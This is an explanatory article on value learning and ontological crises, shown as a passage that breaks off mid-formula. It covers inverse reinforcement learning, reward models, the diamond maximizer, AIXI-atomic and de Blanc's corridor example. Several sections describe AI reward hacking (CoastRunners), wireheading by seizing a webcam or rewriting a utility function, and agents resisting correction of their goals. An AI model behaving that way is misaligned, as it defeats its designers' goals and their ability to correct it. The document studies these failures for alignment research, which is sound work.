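# Learning human values and keeping them when an agent's model of the world changes

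## Learning values from data and tying them to a model of the world

Value learning is the study of artificial intelligence agents that infer what people want from data, such as people's choices, instead of following a goal that a programmer has fully specified. Researchers turned to it because hand-written goals often fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent rewarded for its score never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect points by crashing around in circles.

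Learning the goal from people may avoid failures like this one, but it creates another problem. The agent can only store what it learns in the terms of its own model of the world. If it later adopts a better model, in which there are only atoms and people are no longer basic objects, a stored goal about people may not refer to anything.

Some terms make this more exact. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A world model is the agent's internal description of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict and plan. The kinds of things a world model contains, such as people, atoms or fields, make up its ontology. Many quantities in a world model are latent variables, meaning that the agent infers them and does not observe them directly. A household robot's camera delivers pixels, and from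 the pixels the robot infers that someone is standing in the kitchen; the person in the kitchen is a latent variable. (People's own values mostly concern latent variables too: someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the happiness, and the smile is only evidence of it.)

To choose an action $a$, the agent computes its expected utility and compares it with that of the alternatives:

$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

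Here $P(x\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$, and $u(x)$ is the utility of that outcome. Both the probabilities and the list of outcomes come from the world model, so $u$ is defined only for outcomes that the ontology can describe.

### Three families of learning algorithm

Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores the states an agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the problem round: given optimal behaviour, find the reward function behind it. Write $a_1$ for the action observed in each state, $P_a$ for the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another after action $a$, and $V^\pi$ for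 the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. A candidate reward function fits the behaviour when

$$P_{a_1}V^\pi \succeq P_a V^\pi \quad\text{for every other action } a$$

so that, from every state, the observed action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any alternative does. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university robotics lecture, derives the condition from the standard equation for optimal behaviour. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison.

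A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because every action then has a value of zero. A great many other reward functions also pass, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They addressed it by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find efficiently. Two of their three algorithms apply when the observer knows the whole policy. The first stores a separate reward for each state, and the second, for very large state spaces, approximates the reward by a weighted sum of features. The third is for the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

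Daniel Dewey's proposal of 2011 does without a single best guess. Dewey's value learner keeps a probability distribution over many candidate utility functions and updates it as evidence arrives. It scores an action by

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the possible complete histories of observations and actions, and $U$ over the candidates. The essay *value learners and wireheading* motivates the rule with a drone that can bring a customer a sandwich either at work or at home. To put illustrative numbers on it, say the drone gives probability 0.7 to the utility function "1 for a sandwich at work" and 0.3 to "1 for a sandwich at home". Flying straight to the workplace scores 0.7. Asking first, at a cost of 0.1, scores 0.9, since the drone then knows which function applies before it delivers. So the agent has a reason to learn. It may also have a reason to cheat,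 because the score rises if the agent can steer towards histories in which the likeliest utility functions are easy to satisfy. The updating rule prevents this only if $P(U\mid h)$ behaves as a genuine conditional probability, so that no action changes its expected value.

Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons need less from people than either of these methods. A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, links the picks to utilities:

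$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single numerical score, and adjust the parameters to minimise $-\log\sigma(u(\text{chosen})-u(\text{rejected}))$ over the collected comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score is harmless because it changes neither the predictions nor the ranking.

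This last method is the most widely used. Lambert writes that Bradley-Terry models account for the majority of preference tuning, the stage of training that fits a language model to human preferences. Other signals are now used alongside them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names verifiable rewards, for answers that a program can check, and rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria for a model judge to assess. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift from reward models that give only a score to ones that write out a critique or a chain of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, crowd workers still help through "preference selection", while post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. Writing values down in English does not solve the problem of vocabulary, because the model still has to connect a word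 like "person" with something in its own world model.

Inverse reinforcement learning has also been applied to language models, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review language-model alignment in its terms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn an explicit reward from demonstrations alone. They describe each response by eight numbers, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, topic proportions and length, and train a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the model's own responses. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to "expert". They used 4,000 demonstrations and a small Qwen model. After ordinary fine-tuning followed by training on this reward, an AI judge preferred the result to the original model in 85.8% of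 untied comparisons, against 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it recovers human values. It also shows how a learned value depends on the vocabulary used to describe responses, since nothing outside the eight numbers can affect the reward.

Dewey's rule, by contrast, remains theoretical because nobody can sum over every possible future history. The usual method also fits a single reward model by maximum likelihood and does not keep a distribution over alternatives.

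### What the data leave open

A small example shows how much a fitted utility function can leave undecided. Let an agent's world model describe things by two features, "human shape" and "has a mind", each either 0 or 1, and let utility be a weighted sum:

$$u = w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{mind}$$

In the training data the two features always occur together. Every comparison is between an outcome with a person in it (1, 1) and an outcome without one (0, 0), and people choose the outcome with the person about 88% of the time. The difference in utility is $w_1+w_2$, and $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, which is 2.

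| Weight on shape | Weight on mind | Predicted preference for the person | Value of a statue | Value of a mind in a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 3 | −1 |

The weights in all four rows predict the training data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. But an agent with the top row's weights would give up a mind in a computer to save a statue, and an agent with the bottom row's weights would consider it bad for such a mind to exist.

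In practice, training always selects some pair of weights. A common penalty on large weights would select (1, 1), the pair with the smallest sum of squares. This even split depends on how the world model happens to encode the features. Suppose the people, their choices and the learning rule stay the same, but the units change so that the model records human shape as 10 when present and 0 when absent. The smallest weights that fit are then about 0.198 on shape and 0.020 on mind, which makes a statue worth 1.98 and a mind in a computer worth 0.02.

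The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons in which the features do not occur together. This works for statues, but less well for minds in computers, which the people giving judgements have never met and may have no settled view about, and it cannot work for cases nobody has thought of. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. Humans care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The proposed solution is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, on the ground that human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others. If someone values a friend's company because of the friend's thoughts and feelings, that is a reason to give the weight to mind rather than to the other features. The inference needs a correct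 account of the structure, though, which the agent also has to learn or be given.

More varied data would at least help with shape and mind, but Armstrong and Mindermann identified a kind of underdetermination that observation cannot remove. What a person does depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Someone who takes a second slice of cake may want cake and plan well, or may want to eat less and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between wants and actions a planner, $p$, a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ completely can conclude only that $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies that equation, such as the one that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

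One might hope that simplicity would settle the matter, since explanations of that sort look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair $(p,R)$, and exhibit three degenerate pairs that are close to the shortest possible:

- a planner that always returns the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero, so that the person wants nothing;
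- a planner that greedily takes the best-rewarded action, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does, so that every mistake was intended;
- a planner that greedily takes the worst-rewarded action, paired with the negative of that reward.

Each of these needs only a few instructions beyond a description of the behaviour itself, which any correct pair has to contain anyway. An account that people would find reasonable has to include much more. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. Another of their results does not depend on it. Take the reasonable pair, reverse the sign of the reward, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it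 receives. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. (All of this is relative to a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always design a language in which the right answer happens to be short.)

The sigmoid formula gives definite utilities because it assumes a planner that chooses the better option, with random errors that become rarer as the difference in utility grows. If people's errors are systematic, the fitted utilities will include them as if they were preferences. For example, if the people comparing outcomes routinely overlook those who are far away, a reward model will give distant people less weight, whether the cause is indifference or inattention. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises that separate such cases normative assumptions, and conclude that no amount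 of observation can supply them. They still see some hope. Humans constantly judge one another's irrationality and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions, and that a fairly small set might be enough.

### Keeping a formula and keeping its meaning

According to a standard argument, an agent that has learned a good utility function will try to keep it, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds. It considers agents that can rewrite their own utility function at any step. For example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

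How the agent responds to the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, and Everitt and colleagues prove that doing so is optimal by its own standard. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but fails to predict that rewriting itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to the bug and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how rewriting itself will change its later actions. It leaves the bug alone because a successor content with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts remains optimal by the original utility function, at least along the course of events that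 actually occurs.

That result creates two problems. If the original utility function was wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. And if learning works by changing the utility function, the agent has an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. Dewey's rule avoids the second problem because the inner sum $\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$ is a fixed function of the history, so the agent learns more about its values while its overall objective stays the same.

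The proof covers changes to the formula but not changes to what its terms refer to. Such changes cannot arise in its setting, because Everitt and colleagues define utility on sequences of actions and inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts to explain them. But if the utility function is "the number of living people", where "living people" is a variable in the world model, the agent can keep the formula intact and still lose its goal by adopting a model with no such variable. Being realistic does not help, because the agent would have to judge any new definition of "people" by scoring the consequences with its present utility function, which is undefined for outcomes described in terms of atoms. This is an ontological crisis, a term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc for the situation of an agent whose goal is not well defined in the new ontology it has adopted.

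Standard decision theory offers little guidance on learning values, because it deals with uncertainty about facts and takes values as fixed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) relaxes this assumption by extending an established framework for rational choice to cover refinements in an agent's values. It proves a counterpart of the value of information theorem for these refinements. However, a refinement starts from values that already make sense, and in an ontological crisis the agent's values no longer do.

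### Four steps, and an agent that valued people

The design problem divides into four steps, which can go wrong separately.

1. Learn. The agent infers a utility function from behaviour, comparisons or written instructions.
2. Bind. Someone, or some procedure, specifies which parts of the world model the terms of the utility function refer to. Designers do not write a modern agent's world model by hand, so they have to find the relevant parts inside whatever training has produced. This search is the problem of ontology identification.
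3. Work across levels. A multi-level model describes the same thing at several levels of detail, for example as a person and as cells. The utility function has to give compatible answers at each level, and must not count someone once as a person and again as some thirty trillion cells.
4. Rebind. After the world model has changed, the agent binds the same values again.

A fault at one step can stay hidden until a later one. Every human shape came with a mind during training, so the pairs of weights on shape and mind worked equally well. Once the agent has to pick out people among arrangements of atoms, the pair it learned determines which arrangements it counts as people.

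For example, an AI might learn to value people while its world model treats them as basic objects. Each person is either present or absent, like a piece on a chessboard, and utility rises with the number present. The AI then adopts a model that predicts better but contains only atoms, with their positions and motions, and nothing labeled "person". Any proposal for rebinding the AI's values to the new model has to answer three questions about this case.

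A proposal for preserving values when the agent's model changes has to work for ordinary people, or its other merits hardly matter. Someone sitting in a chair, whom the agent would have recognised easily using its old model, is represented in the new one as some $10^{28}$ atoms among many more. The agent has to give that arrangement of atoms roughly the value it gave the person before.

The old model had a sharp line between a person and no person, but the atomic model has a continuous range of arrangements, including borderline cases such as embryos, people in irreversible comas and a hypothetical computer that runs a human mind. The old utility function did not assign values to most of these cases, and the people who supplied the training data may disagree about them, so it is unclear whether a right answer exists for the agent to recover.

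Some things an agent values may have no counterpart in its new model of the world. Suppose the old model gave each person a soul and the utility function counted saved souls, but the new model contains only atoms, and no arrangement of atoms is a soul. If the agent now treats the number of souls as zero, every action has the same expected utility and it has no reason to do anything. If it moves the value to something nearby, such as a person's character or peace of mind, it keeps a goal but needs a reason to choose that substitute over another. People who lose their faith face a similar choice, and they don't all make it the same way.

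## The diamond maximizer: a goal written in terms of atoms

Borderline cases such as embryos make the person example hard to judge, because people may never have settled the right answer. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed a problem that avoids this difficulty by giving the agent a much simpler goal. The task is to describe a program that, if run, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may use unlimited computing power.

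Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds made by sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path, as in relativity. An early wording said three other carbon atoms, which would have led an agent to make graphite, and was changed to four after a reader, Malcolm Ocean, questioned it.

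Diamonds are much simpler than human values, so the complexity of the goal can't explain a failure to specify it. The problem is still extremely hard, which Yudkowsky takes to show that complex values are only part of what makes alignment difficult. The "unreflective" diamond maximizer is a further simplification. It runs on a computer separate from the universe it acts on, and it faces no other agents that could predict its choices. This probably leaves ontology identification as the main difficulty. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the diamond problem might not be much easier than the real one.

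Arbital's companion page *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two gaps in the programmer's knowledge. The programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons are made of quarks and quarks may be made of something else. Or the programmer may know the physics perfectly but not know which numbers in the agent's memory stand for diamonds.

### Why AIXI cannot count diamonds

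The usual starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. A hypothesis here is a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer program) that reads AIXI's actions and outputs a prediction of what AIXI will receive in return, namely sensory data, such as the bits from a webcam, and a numerical reward. Shorter programs start with more weight. In the standard version, a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets

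$$w(q)\propto 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. Programs whose predictions turn out wrong drop out, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. (A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$.)

Making AIXI maximize diamond would require replacing the predicted reward with a predicted amount of diamond. The reward is easy to find because every program writes it to a known place in a known format. Information about diamonds, if a program has any, is somewhere in its working memory, which it can use in any way that yields good predictions.

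A technical tutorial on the discussion forum LessWrong gives an extreme case. One program might predict the webcam's output by simulating a large universe in which an advanced civilization evolves, and then getting that civilization to make the predictions. To extract the amount of diamond in AIXI's real surroundings, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, work out how its members think and locate their concept of diamond. Even then, this would work only if they had already calculated how much diamond there was outside the simulation. AIXI's hypotheses include every program, and no general rule can do this for all of them.

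Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would avoid having to find diamonds in its world model, but it would change the goal. AIXI could then get more reward by seizing control of its webcam and feeding it pictures. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, raise the same worry about any agent whose score depends only on its observations. A score that avoids this has to depend on the environment itself, which brings back the problem of finding diamonds in a model of that environment. Soares and Fallenstein list ontology identification as an open technical problem and ask which types of world model make a solution possible.

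### An agent whose world contains only atoms

One response is to let the agent consider only hypotheses that a programmer can read. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but nothing about atomic nuclei. They build a variant that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic. Every hypothesis is a complete simulated universe of classical atoms, with up to $10^{100}$ particles spread over up to $10^{50}$ light-years, and all the simulations store atoms in the same format. Each atom is an object with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it has bonds with. The utility function counts objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects of type 6. If $N(h,a)$ is that count in universe $h$ after action $a$, over some fixed period, the agent maximizes

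$$EU(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid\text{data})\,N(h,a)$$

Two further assumptions keep the example simple. The first is that the simulations include ad hoc rules that reproduce everything the programmers have observed, because classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong (it predicts that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths). The second is that each simulated universe contains a single computer, with a known rule for turning the simulated light that reaches its webcam into data, so the agent knows where it is. Real agents have no such rule, and how an agent could infer a universe that contains and computes it is a separate problem, which Soares discusses in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

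The design does what its programmers want as long as the agent sees only what they had seen. Problems start when it sees something new, such as uranium splitting into barium and krypton. In all of the agent's hypotheses, an atom of type 92 is a basic object with no parts, so it cannot split into atoms of types 56 and 36. AIXI-atomic cannot reach the common-sense conclusion that atoms have nuclei and that carbon is whatever has six protons, because none of its hypotheses include protons as basic objects.

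The agent can still explain the data by supposing that the universe consists of classical atoms that form an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. This is probably the simplest hypothesis the agent has left, even though it looks absurd. Suppose, for illustration, that the alternative is to patch the atomic rules with an exception for each surprising experiment, at 100 bits per exception, and that the computer and its program take a million bits to describe. After 10,000 surprising experiments, the two explanations are equally long. Each further surprising experiment adds 100 bits to the patched theory and nothing to the other, which multiplies the odds in favour of the computer by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

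The utility function still applies under this hypothesis. It counts only carbon atoms that are basic objects, and those are all outside the simulation, in the enormous computer or around it. The diamonds the programmers had in mind are patterns in the computer's memory and count for nothing, so the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond outside. Arbital admits that it isn't obvious what this would look like. The agent might run experiments to learn how the supposed computer responds to its actions, and its utility function would give it no reason to spare anything in the programmers' world.

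### One chance in a million

Expanding the agent's restricted hypotheses to include nuclear worlds doesn't help if its utility function stays the same. The LessWrong tutorial imagines an agent that can represent universes with other laws of physics, but whose utility function returns 0 for them because it finds no carbon atoms there.

Suppose that after the experiments this agent gives probability 0.999999 to an ordinary nuclear world and 0.000001 to a world with fundamental carbon and an enormous computer. It can either convert a mountain into a million tonnes of diamond or put the same effort into a scheme that, if anything exists outside the simulation, would produce five tonnes of diamond there on average.

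| Action | Utility in the nuclear world | Utility in the world with fundamental carbon | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the mountain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the scheme | 0 | 5 | 0.000005 |

The agent pursues the scheme. If its utility function also counted nuclei with six protons, converting the mountain would score 999,999 and the scheme would still score 0.000005.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of the world with fundamental carbon, and let $c$ be the constant utility that the function returns for nuclear worlds. Then

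$$EU(a)=p\,E[N\mid a,\text{ fundamental carbon}]+(1-p)\,c$$

and the action $a$ affects only the first term. As long as $p$ is above zero and the same for every action, neither $p$ nor $c$ changes the order in which the agent ranks its options. Setting $p=1$ gives AIXI-atomic, which behaves identically. Giving a world no probability and being indifferent to everything that happens in it come to the same thing in practice.

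More evidence for nuclear physics would therefore not change the agent's choices unless it reduced $p$ to exactly zero. Someone who checked only the agent's predictions would find them excellent, because the agent is almost certain of the right physics.

### Whether the agent ever changes its ontology

In October 2011 Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of AI ontology crises on LessWrong. One commenter objected that the kind of AI Armstrong seemed to have in mind can never abandon its original ontology, because its designers write both its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in that ontology. The AI would model its observations in the old terms if its hypotheses were expressive enough, and become increasingly confused if they weren't, but its utility function would apply as before in both cases. The commenter contrasted this AI with the agents described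 in de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which explicitly move from one ontology to another.

AIXI-atomic supports the objection. It ends with the ontology it started with, and its goal is well defined at every step, so by de Blanc's definition it never has a crisis. The enormous computer is its way of modeling new observations in the old terms. If the programmers had limited the simulated universes to a size too small for such a computer, the agent would presumably have ended up confused instead.

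None of this helps the programmers, who wanted diamonds in their own universe and have an agent that is indifferent to them. The commenter allowed for this possibility, noting that a utility function may no longer correspond to reality in the way its human designers intended. A safeguard that checked only for undefined utilities would therefore miss AIXI-atomic's failure.

The commenter also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI this way. That seems right, since developers today would sooner train a network to value diamonds than write down type numbers. But an agent that learns its own representation can lose track of diamonds even if it discovers no new physics. Arbital expects a real diamond maximizer to find a more efficient representation of diamonds long before it discovers anything about what they consist of. A utility function defined in terms of type 6 objects would then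 fail because the agent no longer stored carbon in that form.

### Binding the goal again

When the agent discovered nuclei, it should have redefined a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and a bond as a pair of shared electrons, then carried on making diamonds. Arbital calls producing this behaviour the utility rebinding problem. It describes even stating a formula for it as an open problem, though it discusses several partial remedies.

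Transparent priors restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that the utility function can be defined in, such as a language of causes and effects. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects that repeats at each time step. The restriction need not reduce what the agent can explain, because a rich enough causal language can represent any computation. In such a language, a phrase like "the cause of this picture" has a meaning that it lacks for an arbitrary program. The hope is that the hypothesis that predicts best will already contain diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844 on a list that the programmers know how to find.

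However, a language that can represent any computation can also represent a network that simulates another program that simulates the world. AIXI-atomic had this problem because, although all its hypotheses were readable, the winning one described a computer simulating the world. The remedy works only if the real world has a short, direct description in the chosen language, and programmers can't be sure of that before they know the physics.

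Given a readable model, a program could search it for the structure of carbon: things made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, joined by shared electrons to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The programmers could repeat the search after every change to the model, without knowing in advance where the category had ended up. But a description precise enough to identify carbon relies on physics that AIXI-atomic's programmers lacked. If they had searched only for things bonded to four others of the same kind, a silicon crystal would also have matched. The full description is also too narrow, because requiring six neutrons excludes carbon-14. Carbon is also a favourable case because its structure hardly varies. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses simpler cases of reduction separately from multiple realizability, where different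 underlying structures can make up the same kind of thing.

Arbital sketches a toy version of the problem that researchers could study. An agent learns a small Bayesian network from its observations, and its goal concerns something fairly remote from them, such as the cause of their cause. A program has to find the goal's target in whatever network the agent has learned. When new information changes the network, the agent should smoothly adjust what it pursues. A full theory would also have to show that the agent has no incentive to influence the search. Otherwise, an agent that could make the program pick out something plentiful, like sand, would have a reason to do so. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of the goal category as a historical fact, which its future actions cannot alter.

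A definition by cause needs no physics. The programmers label some pictures as diamonds and others as something else, and define diamond as whatever causes the first set. Discovering nuclei wouldn't change this definition, since diamonds cause the pictures whatever they are made of. But every picture has many causes, including the light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of pictures might narrow these down. Pictures of diamonds grown in a laboratory, for instance, would rule out geological pressure. The definition also has to still work when a powerful agent maximizes whatever fits it. If the labels failed to exclude some other white, sparkly material that is easier to make, the agent would make that instead.

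Definitions by cause have a stranger weakness, which Arbital calls Christiano's hack. Suppose the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, and one of them predictably simulates a great many agents with exactly the same sensory data as this one. The agent cannot distinguish itself from the simulated copies, so it should conclude that it is probably one of them. The most probable cause of its pictures is then whatever the distant superintelligence has chosen.

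If a search by structure or by cause finds several candidates, Arbital's proposal is for the agent to ask its programmers which one they meant, especially if the candidates call for different plans. To do that, the agent has to find its programmers in the new model. The LessWrong tutorial gives the example of an agent whose instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which now finds only quantum fields. That agent can't identify whom to ask, so it can't use their answer to repair its goal. Defining the programmers as whatever arrives through a particular webcam avoids the search, but it makes the agent depend on that webcam and lets it choose its own answers by taking control of the input. The agent might instead look for whoever caused its code to exist, but this is another search by structure and cause and can go wrong in the same ways.

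A commenter on Arbital's page rejects the premise of this worry, arguing that serious proposals do not tie the word "programmer" to part of a fixed ontology by hand. In the commenter's view, the AI would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and whatever method it used the first time should work again under a new physical theory. A later comment reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response. The response is a good objection to hand-written links, and it suggests that much of AIXI-atomic's trouble comes from its type numbers. It is less reassuring about what the agent would learn the second time, because the old data would constrain the new concept no more tightly than they constrained the old one, and a more detailed model may contain more candidates that fit the data equally well. The later comment acknowledges that getting agents to care about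 things in the real world is a real problem, but calls the diamond maximizer a strange way to attack it.

If an AI runs on fixed algorithms with a known representation, or if people can read each update to its model quickly enough, the programmers might be able to inspect the model and rebind the goal by hand. For this reason, Arbital lists ontology identification among the problems more likely to be avoided in practice. It also describes multi-level models as likely to help, since a concept of diamond held separately from the concept of atoms might survive a change in how the model represents atoms.

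### People in place of diamonds

If the utility function counts basic objects labeled "person", an agent that learns enough biology to give probability 0.999999 to worlds that contain only atoms will find no people in those worlds. It will assign an expected utility of 0 to saving all eight billion people alive today and 0.000001 to a scheme that would add, on average, one fundamental person in the remaining worlds, so it will choose the scheme. The agent fails to count even someone sitting in a chair as a person. Borderline cases such as embryos pose no special difficulty because they get the same zero as everyone else.

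The sum also means that the agent that counted saved souls loses all reason to act only if it is certain that there are no souls. If it gives any probability to worlds with souls where its actions could make a difference, it will act for those worlds and ignore what happens in all the others.

The remedies are harder to apply to people than to diamonds. Nobody can describe a person in terms of atoms as well as they can describe carbon, and any attempt would decide, perhaps by accident, how much a chimpanzee counts. Both bodies and minds are among the causes of photographs of people, so defining a person by what caused the photographs leaves the earlier problem that every human shape in the training data came with a mind. Asking the programmers is circular because they are people too, and an agent that can no longer find people in its model cannot find anyone to ask.

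Arbital compares this with the distress some people feel at the thought that only atoms exist. On this account, human desires evolved together with the brain's built-in way of representing other people, and they respond to that representation. Imagining a cloud of atoms does not trigger those desires, so a person may conclude that nothing made of atoms could matter. Most people who accept atomic theory still recognise and care about their friends, presumably because learning physics leaves the built-in representation in place. An agent that replaced its whole model would lose any such representation.

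## The corridor: translating a utility function from an old model to a new one

An agent that replaces its whole model of the world can keep the old one and compare the two to find which states of the new model correspond to which states of the old. De Blanc turned this idea into an algorithm for small models in the 2011 paper that introduced ontological crises.

The paper's motivating case is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so if the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it is no longer obvious what its goal should be. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs would avoid the problem, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate those inputs, as AIXI might manipulate its webcam.

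### Finite state models

The algorithm applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states hidden from the agent. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading whose probabilities depend only on that new state. A model with $n$ states consists of one $n\times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$, and one output matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$, and column $j$ of $A$ lists the probabilities of the readings in state $j$.

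de Blanc's example is a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at neither end or at the right end. With one row for each of these readings and one column for each cell, the output matrix $A_0$ is

| Reading | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
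| Neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns are identical, so the agent can only tell the second cell from the third by moving. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, and its utility function is not defined for a corridor of that length.

To translate the utility function, de Blanc looks for a stochastic map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The entry $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability with which new state $j$ counts as old state $i$, so every column adds up to 1. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it counts as:

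$$U'(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

$U'$ is $U$ composed with $\phi$. Each value of $U'$ is an average of values of $U$, so no new state can be worth more than the best old state or less than the worst.

de Blanc suggests that in practice a programmer might write a utility function for one comprehensible ontology and have a program translate it to all the others before the agent starts running. This would help the agent that gave up a mountain of diamond for a one-in-a-million chance of fundamental carbon, because a translated utility function would no longer return 0 for every nuclear world.

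de Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, $\phi$ is an isomorphism that pairs each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ is nearly an isomorphism.

The third requirement matters most, since an agent has no reason to switch to an identical model. De Blanc argues that it will usually be relevant because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble reality and therefore the other. That is reasonable for corridors of four and five cells, but much less clear when people are like pieces on a chessboard in one model and the other contains only atoms. Both might predict well, but one has a handful of states and the other an astronomical number, and the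 third requirement doesn't specify how to translate between models that differ this much.

### Scoring a map by bisimulation

To measure how close a map is to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrows the idea of bisimulation from the theory of concurrent computer systems and their formal verification (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024, *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*). Here it means that either model can simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model would have predicted directly. Translating back requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.

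The mismatch between two predictions is their Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the algorithm treats as true and $q$ is the approximation. If $p$ is certain of one outcome, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that $q$ gives to that outcome. For matrices, $D$ is the sum over the columns. The algorithm looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimize

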